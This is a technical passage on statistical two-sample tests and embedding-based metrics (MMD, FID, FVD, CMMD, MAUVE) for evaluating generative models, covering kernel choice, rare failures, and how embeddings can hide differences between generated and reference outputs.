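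As the sample grows, the width chosen by the median rule approaches the median of a mixture of distances within the reference, within the model's outputs and between the two. Garreau and colleagues compared this value with the width that maximizes a measure of test power. When two normal distributions had very different means, the two widths were almost identical, though the researchers could not explain why. When the distributions differed in variance, the median rule chose a kernel that was too wide, but this mattered little if the change in variance was small.

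Setting the kernel width to the median distance between outputs works less well when the distributions differ on a much finer scale than their overall spread, according to Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. This could easily happen with text. In an evaluation that covers many topics, most pairs of outputs are about different ones, so the median distance reflects how far apart the topics are. A change in phrasing within each topic may move outputs a much shorter distance.

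The median rule is a reasonable default for ordinary differences. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tried six widths, repeating each test 500 times. The median rule was broadly competitive with the best fixed width, while widths of 0.1 and 10 had noticeably lower power. The choice of width also matters less with more data. In a toy experiment with Gaussian kernels, *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels* (2019) found that width had less effect on missed detections as the sample grew.

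### Rare failures

Changing the width does much less to help with a failure that is rare. Suppose a model behaves like the reference P except in a fraction ε of cases, when it produces a failure drawn from a distribution F. Its average feature is

(1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_F,

where μ_P and μ_F are the average features of P and F. Subtracting μ_P leaves ε(μ_F − μ_P). The distance between the reference and the model is therefore

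MMD(P, model) = ε × MMD(P, F).

If a model's outputs match the reference distribution except for a rare failure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the outputs and the reference is exactly proportional to how often the failure occurs, for every kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD cannot exceed √2, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs can produce an MMD of at most 0.0014, however bad the failure is.

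An example from Sriperumbudur and colleagues shows how little the severity of a failure can affect the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The reference always outputs 0, while the model outputs n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the failure becomes rarer but more extreme. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, stays at 1. The squared MMD is about 2/n² and goes to zero, because the kernel treats all outputs more than a few kernel widths from 0 as equally dissimilar to it.

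The sample size follows from a result of Gretton and colleagues: the smallest MMD that a test can distinguish from zero shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of outputs from each side. Write D for MMD(P, F). The failure becomes detectable when εD reaches c/√n, where c depends on the kernel, the reference and the power required. Solving for n gives

n = c²/(ε²D²).

If a failure becomes ten times rarer, the evaluator needs 100 times as many outputs. For ε = 0.001, the factor 1/ε² is one million.

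The constant c²/D² can be near one. For a standard normal reference, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and failures that all land on one distant point, D² is about 1.58. For an even chance of detection at the 5% level, c² is about 1.5, and the test needs about 950,000 outputs from each side. If the failures are instead very different from one another, D² drops to about 0.58 and the required number of outputs from each side rises to about 2.6 million.

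An evaluator who already has a reliable detector for the failure needs far fewer outputs. If the failure occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the probability of seeing at least one case in n outputs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 outputs. The number of outputs needed grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the failure rate. If the reference never fails in this way and the detector gives no false alarms, a single case is enough to show that the model differs.

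The detector has this advantage because ordinary outputs add no noise to its result. Under a general-purpose kernel, ordinary outputs differ from one another in many ways, and that variation hides the effect of a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs. False alarms add some noise to the detector's result. If it catches every failure but also flags 1% of ordinary outputs, the evaluator has to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of about 1.1%. The evaluator needs about 80,000 outputs from each side for an even chance of detecting that difference.

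When no detector exists, the evaluator can try to make the failure more common, for example by choosing prompts likely to provoke it. Raising its frequency tenfold cuts the sample needed for an MMD test by a factor of about 100.

### Embeddings with many dimensions

An embedding that turns each output into d numbers has d dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out that a small error in estimating MMD does not help if MMD itself shrinks faster than the error as d grows. Many researchers had believed that kernel tests work well in high dimensions, partly because the estimation error does not grow with d.

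Reddi and colleagues also object to how earlier experiments had added dimensions. If the means of two normal distributions differ by 1 in every dimension, each new dimension adds evidence, and the task becomes easier as d grows. They instead keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, which measures how much information a sample carries about which distribution it came from. For normal distributions with variance 1 in each dimension, the divergence stays constant if the means differ by 1 in the first dimension and agree in all the others. With the divergence held constant, power fell as d grew at every kernel width they tried.

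For these distributions, they derive the approximation

MMD² ≈ 1/[s²(1 + 2/s²)^(d/2 + 1)].

In 100 dimensions, the squared MMD is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ with a kernel of width s = 1 and about 0.004 with s = 10. The median rule chooses a width on the order of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With s = √d, the squared MMD shrinks roughly as 1/d as d grows. The noise shrinks more slowly, as 1/√d, so detecting the same shift takes about nine times as many outputs in 1,000 dimensions as in 10.

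The median rule maximized power in this example, but when Reddi and colleagues used Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, kernels much wider than the median rule's had more power.

High dimensions can also turn a Gaussian kernel into a comparison of means. If the entries of an embedding are independent and normal, the squared distances between outputs in 1,000 dimensions typically vary by only about 4% around their average. Over that range the kernel is almost a straight line, as in the wide limit above, even when its width is set to the median distance. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar loss in a distance-based test of whether two long lists of numbers are related, which has only trivial power if the relationship is nonlinear and the individual entries are uncorrelated.

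The entries of real embeddings are usually correlated, so the number of dimensions overstates the problem. In the experiments by Radzikowski and Modrzejewski described earlier, a Gaussian kernel with the default width could still detect a small loss of spread in real embeddings but usually missed a small rotation.

### Choosing or learning a kernel for power

Instead of relying on a rule, an evaluator can choose the kernel that gives the test the most power against the difference at hand. Sutherland and colleagues start from an approximation for large samples:

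power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimated squared MMD when the distributions differ. The test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds r. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel has the largest ratio MMD²/σ. Maximizing MMD² alone would not work as well, because rescaling a kernel changes its MMD without changing the test's outcome.

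Choosing the kernel and running the test on the same outputs leads to false alarms, because a kernel selected to separate two samples will pick up some of their chance differences. The standard solution is to split the data, choose the kernel on one part and test on the other.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a neural network. The network converts each output into features, and a Gaussian kernel compares the features. Training adjusts the network to maximize the estimated ratio. The final kernel also includes a plain Gaussian kernel on the original data, so it remains characteristic even if training goes badly.

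A learned kernel can measure similarity differently in different regions of the data. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions that each form nine clusters with the same centers. In one distribution all the clusters are round, and in the other each is stretched differently. A Gaussian kernel needs many samples to detect the difference because it measures similarity the same way in every direction and region, whereas the learned kernel adapts to each cluster.

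The table compares the power of their deep kernel with that of a Gaussian kernel whose width they also optimized. The generated digits came from an image generator. The physics data consist of four measurements from simulated particle collisions, with or without a Higgs boson. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to match the older CIFAR-10 test set.

| Comparison | Samples per side | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
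|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
| Real and generated digits | 1,000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| Collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 3,000 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

The deep kernel helped most with images, where distances between raw pixels poorly reflect differences in content. It made almost no difference for the four physics measurements. An evaluator who starts with a good pretrained embedding may therefore gain less from a deep kernel than the image results suggest.

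The training objective also affected power. With 400 digits in each collection, the same type of kernel reached a power of 0.996 when Liu and colleagues trained it for power, 0.803 when they trained it as a classifier and 0.760 when they trained it to maximize MMD. A common alternative is to train a classifier to separate the two collections and test whether its accuracy on new data is better than chance. This test reached a power of 0.646. Liu and colleagues show that it is equivalent to an MMD test with a very simple kernel, which records only which collection the classifier assigns each output to.

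Outputs used to train the kernel are no longer available for the test, but if the training part is too small, the kernel overfits, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns. This limits how well a learned kernel can detect rare failures, though in principle it could become the detector described above. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs appears only about ten times in 10,000, and an even split leaves about five of those for training.

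Newer tests change what the evaluator learns or how the distance is scaled. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) still splits the data. It fits part of a generative model to each distribution separately, derives a function from the two fits, and compares that function's averages on the held-out data. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales MMD by the lengths of the average feature vectors. This raised average power across its datasets for all four kernels tested, including a deep kernel.

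Another approach avoids splitting by using many kernels at once. MMDAgg, a test described in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), runs a separate MMD test for each kernel on a list and rejects if any of them does. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so MMDAgg uses a stricter cutoff for each test to keep the overall rate at 5%. It remains a standard for comparison, for example in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026). An evaluator who doesn't know the scale of a possible error can list widths from well below to well above the median distance. For the ripples in the formality example, a list with widths of 0.2, 1 and 10 would include a suitable kernel, but a list starting at 1 would not.

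## Choosing an embedding: evidence from images and video

An evaluator who tests many kernel widths still compares only the numbers that the embedding produced. Write φ for the embedding. Applying a kernel k to embeddings amounts to using a single composite kernel on the outputs themselves:

K(x, y) = k(φ(x), φ(y)).

Every average in the MMD formula depends on the outputs only through φ(x) and φ(y), so

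MMD_K(P, Q) = MMD_k(φP, φQ),

where φP is the distribution of the embeddings of outputs from P. If φP and φQ are the same, the distance is zero for every k, characteristic or not. The same is true of FID, of a classifier trained on the embeddings and of any other measure that starts from them. The deep kernel of Liu and colleagues escapes this limit only through its second kernel on the raw data, which may add little power for images.

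When a measure misses a difference, the evaluator can check whether the embedding is at fault by keeping the embedding and changing the statistic. In *What FID Hides*, an optimizer adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 real photographs kept out of the reference. (The real photographs score badly because 512 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features.) Another statistic on the same features, which combines Gaussian kernels of two widths with a method based on ranks, is 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the photographs, so the embedding had preserved the difference that the Fréchet distance missed.

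### Features that discard appearance

Information theory puts the limit on embeddings in a more general form. Let q be the quality of an image, and let I(q; x) be the mutual information between q and the image x, which measures how much x reveals about q. The data processing inequality states that

I(q; x) ≥ I(q; φ(x)).

An embedding therefore cannot contain more information about quality than the image itself does. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, use this inequality to argue against features from recognition networks. A network that learns to recognize dogs should give the same answer for a sharp photograph and a blurred one, so its training encourages it to discard texture, sharpness and other aspects of appearance that people notice. Most such networks also average their features over all positions in the image,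 which makes a local defect harder to detect.

Whether recognition features lose information about quality depends on the embedding. Jia and colleagues write that any compression not optimized for quality must lose some, but the inequality doesn't prove this, because its two sides can be equal.

Their alternative uses an image tokenizer, a network trained to encode each image as 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096 and to reconstruct the image from them. The distance between two collections depends on how often each token, and each pair of neighboring tokens, occurs in each collection. When they distorted 1,000 images at ten levels of severity, the distance rose with every level for each type of distortion they show.

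Jia and colleagues call the token space lossless, but 128 tokens can carry at most 1,536 bits, about a thousandth of the 1.57 million bits in an uncompressed 256-by-256 color image. The data processing inequality applies to tokens too. The advantage of tokens is that reconstructing an image requires some information about its texture and sharpness, while naming the object in it may not.

### Embeddings that keep every input distinct

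An embedding is injective if it maps different outputs to different lists of numbers. When k is characteristic, the composite kernel K is characteristic exactly when the embedding is injective. If two texts a and b share an embedding, the distance between a model that always writes a and one that always writes b is zero. If no two texts share an embedding, each text has the same probability as its embedding, so different distributions over texts give different distributions over embeddings.

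Language models have this property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different texts produce different internal states at the last token. Each state is a list of numbers that can serve as an embedding of the text.

The proof starts with two fixed texts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (near every point it equals a convergent power series), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that gives the two texts different states. A random initialization therefore has probability zero of giving them the same state. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because if the parameters have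 probability zero of being in any set with no volume before a step, the same is true after it. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 texts, which required about 5 billion comparisons per model, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two texts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

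The theorem has limits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are invertible only on inputs made of real tokens, not on arbitrary lists of numbers. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a final state of 4,096 numbers. At 32 bits per number, there are more possible texts of about 7,800 tokens than possible states, so some of those texts must share a state.

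Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. A similar count shows that Inception must give some different images the same embedding, because its 2,048 features occupy 65,536 bits at the same precision, far fewer than an image does. But nearly all possible images are noise, so the count doesn't show whether two realistic images ever share an embedding.

Even an injective embedding can place two outputs too close together for a finite sample to separate. Suppose again that the embedding is a formality score with a standard normal distribution in the reference, and that every text from the model scores 0.01 higher. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is about 0.00002, and the evaluator would need nearly 80,000 texts each from the model and the reference for an even chance of detecting the change. The best possible test for a shift in the mean would need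 about as many. If another embedding turned the same change into a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, about 30 texts from each would be enough.

An injective embedding keeps all inputs distinct, but that is not enough to make it useful for comparing models. For example, we could give every possible text its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that text and 0 for all others. All different texts would then be equally far apart. Long texts from a model rarely repeat exactly, so the estimated MMD would be zero for almost any two models. A useful embedding has to make the differences an evaluator cares about large compared with ordinary variation, and whether it does depends on how the network learned its features.

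### Inception features and ImageNet classes

Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the features used for FID come from its next-to-last layer. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined how much FID depends on those classes, using FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, as their main example. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigns the portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". The researchers added one generated image to 49,999 others and measured how sensitive FID was to the features at each location in that image. On average, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face.

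They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator, StyleGAN2. They selected generated images so that each class was the top prediction as often as in the real set, which lowered FID by about 10%. In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 candidates, weighted them to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. FID fell by 42% to 72% across five datasets. Images with high and low weights looked equally good, and both groups contained realistic faces and obvious failures.

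The table shows how much the Fréchet distance on FFHQ fell when they computed it with other embeddings. The selection itself always used Inception.

| Embedding | What the network learned to do | Top class matched | Weights optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Predict ImageNet classes | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Predict ImageNet classes | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | Group images without class labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
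| CLIP | Match images with captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

Most of the gain is therefore specific to networks that learned ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite another case in which the CLIP-based distance fell by about 40% and the images did look better, which suggests that the small drop here isn't just because CLIP responds weakly to everything. KID, which uses the same Inception features, improved just as much as FID, so replacing the Fréchet distance with KID didn't help here.

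Objects such as seat belts appear about as often in the selected images as in the reference, so the selected images do resemble it more closely in that respect. It is reasonable for FID to reflect this, but a drop of two thirds is far out of proportion to the importance of such objects in a collection of faces.

A model can also gain this advantage by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose training used a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. The two models had similar FIDs, although Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP-based distance. The researchers still consider FID dependable for following a single training run. The risk arises when comparing models with different designs or training methods.

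### Damaged images with a better FID

Damage to images can also lower FID. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) took images from the text-to-image model Muse and encoded them as grids of tokens. They swapped each token for a random one with probability 0.2, then decoded the grids back into images. FID measured against COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, improved from 21.40 to 18.02, even though the damage was plainly visible.

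They also compared the full Muse model with a version that stopped refining its images early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people looked at one image from each version without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the full model's image in 92.5% of cases. FID and KID, computed on COCO captions, both favored the version that stopped early:

| Measure (lower is better) | Full model | Stopped early |
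|---|---|---|
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD as an alternative. It is the squared MMD between CLIP embeddings under a Gaussian kernel of width 10, multiplied by 1,000 for readability. CMMD agreed with the raters and rose from 0.721 to 1.190 for the images with random tokens.

CMMD changes both the embedding and the kernel, so these results don't directly show which change matters. In the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues justify the Gaussian kernel by writing it as an infinite sum of polynomial kernels, which captures moments of every order. But the sum they print is for a width of about 0.7, and CMMD uses a width of 10. CLIP embeddings have length one, so no two are more than 2 apart, and at width 10 the kernel only varies between 0.98 and 1. Like any very wide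 Gaussian kernel, it compares little besides means, so CMMD is close to ten times the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. All higher moments together can add only about 0.1 to CMMD.

The Gaussian kernel's sensitivity to higher moments therefore can't explain why CMMD did better than KID. CLIP is the more likely reason, although no longer comparing covariances may also have helped. Comparing mean Inception features would settle this.

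The wide kernel also makes some losses of variety hard to detect. In the earlier example, a model gives only two of four kinds of answer, and the embeddings of those two are at opposite corners of a square. Its CMMD would be about 0.025, much lower than the 0.721 of the full Muse model, whose images people liked.

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, so it covers far more subjects than ImageNet, but *M3-Score* notes that these were natural images. An evaluator of synthetic X-rays can't assume that CLIP separates the features that matter to a radiologist. Researchers in medical image synthesis still report FID more often than any other measure, even though its embedding was trained on ordinary photographs.

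### Flicker in generated video

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the Fréchet formula to features of I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions in Kinetics-400 video clips. Recognizing an action often requires little information about motion. For example, a network can identify "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, because the instrument appears in no other category.

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, measured how much FVD responds to movement. They made two sets of distorted videos by warping or blurring real ones. In one set, every frame of a video received the same distortion. In the other, each frame received a new random distortion of the same strength, which made the video flicker. The individual frames were about equally bad in both sets, with FIDs that differed by at most 1.1%. Flicker raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%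 across six datasets, with the smallest increase for videos of faces.

These percentages don't by themselves show that FVD is too insensitive, because nobody knows how much a measure should rise when a video flickers. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ge and colleagues generated 16,384 videos, froze each one by repeating its first frame 16 times, and selected 2,048 of them with the weighting method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. They also repeated the experiment with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of videos. Here are the results for the generator DIGAN on time-lapse videos of the sky:

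| Videos | FVD with I3D | FVD with VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated videos with motion | 157 | 175 |
| Frozen videos | 231 | 408 |
| Frozen videos, selected to lower the score | 116 | 363 |

With I3D as the embedding, a set of frozen videos, in which nothing moves, got a better Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) than the generator's ordinary output. Across ten combinations of generator and dataset, selecting which frozen videos to include lowered their FVD by 32% to 55% with I3D, but only by 5% to 13% with VideoMAE-v2.

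Ge and colleagues attributed most of VideoMAE's advantage to its training task. They compared two networks of the same size trained on the same videos. The network trained to fill in hidden parts of the videos was much more sensitive to flicker than the one trained to predict action labels. Sensitivity also depended on the training videos. After additional training on clips that look alike and differ mainly in movement, VideoMAE-v2 was at least three times as sensitive as it was after additional training on a larger version of Kinetics.

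The choice of embedding can reverse a comparison between real systems. One variant of the generator StyleGAN-V produces long videos in which the movement collapses into a repeating pattern. For 128-frame videos, this variant had a better (lower) FVD than the original with I3D, 173 to 191, but a worse one with VideoMAE-v2, 617 to 333.

### Splitting a Fréchet distance by direction

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, developed a way to find out which features account for a Fréchet distance. Their method uses the fact that the squared Fréchet distance is also a transport cost. Suppose we move the normal distribution fitted to the reference onto the one fitted to the generated outputs, in the way that minimizes the average squared distance traveled. That minimum is the squared Fréchet distance. If T(x) is the destination of a point x and w is a direction in embedding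 space, the directional Fréchet distance is

FD(w) = E[(wᵀ(x − T(x)))²],

the average squared movement along w. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these values add up to the whole squared distance.

For example, an embedding might have two independent entries. On the first, the mean of the generated outputs is 2 higher than the reference mean. On the second, their standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1. The squared distance is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, and the first entry accounts for 94% of it.

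To find the directions that contribute most, Lee and Kim use the matrix

M = E[(x − T(x))(x − T(x))ᵀ].

Its first eigenvector is the direction with the largest FD(w), the second is the largest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

They applied this to images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from 30,000 COCO captions. The model starts from noise and refines it in a chosen number of steps, here 50. The FID was 14.6. The first of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of it, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

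To interpret these unlabeled directions, Lee and Kim wrote a pair of opposing descriptions for each of 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the COCO photographs closest to each description and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They approximated each direction by a combination of a few concepts. The first direction mainly represented simplicity of composition, and its cosine similarity to its approximation was 0.74. The generated images were simpler than the COCO photographs by 0.69 standard deviations. The second was less clear, mixing brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, and the generated images varied less along it than the photographs did.

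### Why more sampling steps can raise FID

The decomposition helps explain why Stable Diffusion's FID on COCO gets worse when it takes more steps, even though its images score higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Lee and Kim generated eight sets of images with 15 to 50 steps and measured all of them along the directions from the 50-step set. The first direction contributed 0.66 of each point by which FID rose, as the images became simpler and less like COCO's cluttered scenes.

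For each point that FID rose, the first 440 or so directions together added 1.62 points and the remaining 1,600 subtracted 0.62. The additional steps brought the images closer to COCO in many small ways, but the shift toward simple compositions outweighed these improvements.

Whether FID rises also depends on the reference. Lee and Kim compared generated images with six reference collections, using each collection's own captions as prompts. Additional steps moved the average Inception features in a similar direction in all six comparisons, but FID worsened against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, barely changed against a collection of attractive images, and improved against two collections of faces. A rise in FID on COCO can therefore accurately reflect that the images have moved away from COCO, even while each image gets better. This may explain part of the disagreement between FID and the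 human raters in the Muse experiment, who judged single images rather than how closely the whole set resembled COCO.

The label "simplicity" may be too narrow for the first direction, which is almost identical to the difference between the two average embeddings and so includes whatever else differs on average. When Lee and Kim measured the simplicity concept by itself, it accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the increase. They also repeated the 50-step analysis with DINOv2, a network that learned without labels. The first direction again mainly represented simplicity and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. The effect of simplicity is therefore not limited to Inception features, though its share of the distance depends on the embedding.

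The method can only divide up what the Fréchet distance contains, so it cannot reveal a difference that the distance has missed.

### The same flicker under two video encoders

Lee and Kim also recreated the steady and flickering videos of Ge and colleagues from 2,048 real clips. The directions that separate the real clips from the steady distorted ones represent damage to appearance, and the directions that separate the steady clips from the flickering ones represent flicker. Lee and Kim then calculated how much of the distance between the real and flickering clips, at medium severity, lay along the top ten directions of each kind.

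| Encoder and distortion | Along appearance directions | Along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, blur | 66% | 27% |
| I3D, warping | 65% | 50% |
| VideoMAE-v2, blur | 18% | 61% |
| VideoMAE-v2, warping | 28% | 55% |

Changing the encoder reverses the order. With I3D, adding flicker raises FVD only a little because most of the distance comes from damage that the steady videos also have.

The two groups of directions partly overlap, so the shares in a row can add up to more than 100%. For blur, the order stayed the same when Lee and Kim removed the overlap from either group. For warping with I3D, the order reversed when they removed the overlap from the appearance directions, so that result is weaker evidence.

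The shift was smaller for videos from ModelScope, a text-to-video generator. With the blur directions, 29% of the distance from real clips in I3D lay along appearance and 15% along flicker, while in VideoMAE-v2 just under 10% lay along each. Most of the distance lay along neither direction, so artificial distortions represent only some of the ways in which generated videos differ from real ones.

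### A protein measure that mostly reflects something else

A measure can also respond to a failure for a different reason than its designers believed. Protein FID uses embeddings from the protein model ESM3 to compare generated protein structures with natural ones. Its designers wanted to detect generators that produce mostly helices, which are easy to fold, and few beta sheets, another common structure. They attributed part of the measured gap between generated and natural structures to missing beta sheets.

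Lee and Kim tested the generator La-Proteina, which produces too few beta sheets, with none in 58% of its structures. Yet the direction that separates helices from sheets accounted for only 5.5% of Protein FID. Another direction, which represents how regular and idealized a structure is, accounted for 66%.

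## Embedding-based metrics for generated text

Text metrics, like image metrics, cannot detect a difference that the embedding removes. MAUVE, a widely used metric for comparing generated texts with human ones, can also lose differences after the embedding step, because it sorts the embeddings into clusters and keeps only the share of texts in each. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *MAUVE* for open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article or a story, where no single answer is correct.

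### How MAUVE works

MAUVE covers two kinds of error. A model may write texts that people would hardly ever write, such as very repetitive ones, or fail to write texts that people do write. The second kind is common with nucleus sampling, in which the model chooses only among the most probable next words.

Pillutla and colleagues express both errors through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

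where the sum runs over all possible texts x. If P is the human distribution and Q the model's, KL(P‖Q) is large when people often write texts that the model rarely produces. KL(Q‖P) is large when the model often produces texts that people rarely write. Nobody can calculate either one directly, because the human probabilities are unknown and there are far too many possible texts. The divergences also become infinite if one distribution includes a text that the other never produces.

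MAUVE first embeds each text by running it through a language model, GPT-2 Large by default, and taking the model's internal state at the last token. Principal component analysis then shortens the embeddings by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, typically enough to retain 90% of the variance.

Next, the k-means algorithm places k centers among the pooled human and generated embeddings and assigns each embedding to its nearest center. A common choice for k is a tenth of the number of generated texts, so 5,000 texts would give 500 clusters. The texts in each cluster are then counted. From here on, P is the list of cluster frequencies for the human texts, and Q is the list for the generated texts.

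To avoid infinite values, MAUVE compares each list with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates

exp(−c KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c KL(P‖R)).

The constant c, usually 5, controls how quickly the coordinates fall as the divergences grow. The first coordinate is low if the model's texts are unusual for the mixture, and the second is low if the human texts are.

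Suppose there are only two clusters, formal and casual texts. Half of the human texts are formal, but 90% of the model's are.

| λ | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Near 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

MAUVE is the area under this curve once the curve is extended to both axes, which is about 0.67 here. The maximum score, 1, means that the two lists of frequencies are identical.

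On web text, news and stories, Pillutla and colleagues found that text from larger models and text produced with nucleus sampling generally scored closer to human text, and that the scores correlated with human judgments.

The cluster frequencies are also the average features of a kernel that equals 1 when two texts are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. MAUVE and the MMD of this kernel combine the frequencies differently, but for a given set of clusters, both miss exactly the differences that leave the frequencies unchanged.

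Evaluators can also apply the Fréchet distance to text embeddings. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues proposed assessing dialogue systems by the distance between distributions of embeddings. As with images, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Pillutla and colleagues note that it does not distinguish between implausible texts that a model generates and plausible texts that it fails to generate. MAUVE's curve shows these two errors separately, but the area under the curve combines them into one number.

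### Differences inside a cluster

A year after MAUVE appeared, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, worked out what the clustering discards. Every text w belongs to exactly one cluster c, so its probability is the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within that cluster: p(w) = p(c)p(w|c). The same holds for q. Substituting both into the KL divergence splits it into two sums:

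KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)) + Σ p(c) KL(p(·|c)‖q(·|c)).

Both sums run over the clusters. The first compares how often texts fall into each cluster, and the second compares the texts within each cluster. A cluster-based metric estimates only the first. Since the omitted sum cannot be negative, clustering can lower the divergence but not raise it.

For example, suppose a model gives legal and medical advice, and the clusters separate the two topics but not right answers from wrong ones.

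| Text | Cluster | Reference p | Model q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct legal advice | Law | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong legal advice | Law | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Correct medical advice | Medicine | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong medical advice | Medicine | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each cluster holds half of the texts in both distributions, so the cluster-level divergence is zero and MAUVE is 1. The divergence between the texts themselves is

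2 × [0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4)] = 0.6 log 4 ≈ 0.83 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The model is wrong 80% of the time and the reference 20%, yet MAUVE gives the model a perfect score.

Better clusters would reveal this difference. Pimentel and colleagues cite a proof that there is always a clustering that keeps the loss small, but they note that no formula exists for finding it.

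The researchers also checked whether the loss is small in practice. They generated 5,000 texts from each of eight systems, made by combining four sizes of GPT-2 with two sampling methods, and compared them with 5,000 human texts from the web. If the cluster frequencies approximated a model's distribution over texts, the model should tend to give high probability to texts in common clusters. The correlation between cluster frequency and model probability was negative for all four sizes. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, fitted to the same small samples, showed a strong positive correlation.

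Pimentel and colleagues calculated five divergences, including MAUVE's, once from clusters of text embeddings and once from simple word-prediction models. All five correlated better with human ratings when calculated from clusters, and two older divergences then did slightly better than MAUVE's. The clusters therefore explain most of MAUVE's agreement with human ratings, and its new divergence curve adds little. This comparison covers only eight systems from one model family, so it does not show how well cluster-based scores would rank models with other kinds of error.

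In another experiment, the clusters lost a difference that the embeddings retained. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict an article's author, or the topic of an online post, from its cluster. This worked reasonably well when they fitted the clusters to texts that differed in author or topic, but not when they fitted them to general web text. With enough clusters, the ones fitted to general web text did predict whether a review was positive or negative. An evaluator who fits clusters to a broad collection may therefore miss a change in subject or style that the same embeddings could reveal.

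### Removing articles or all common words

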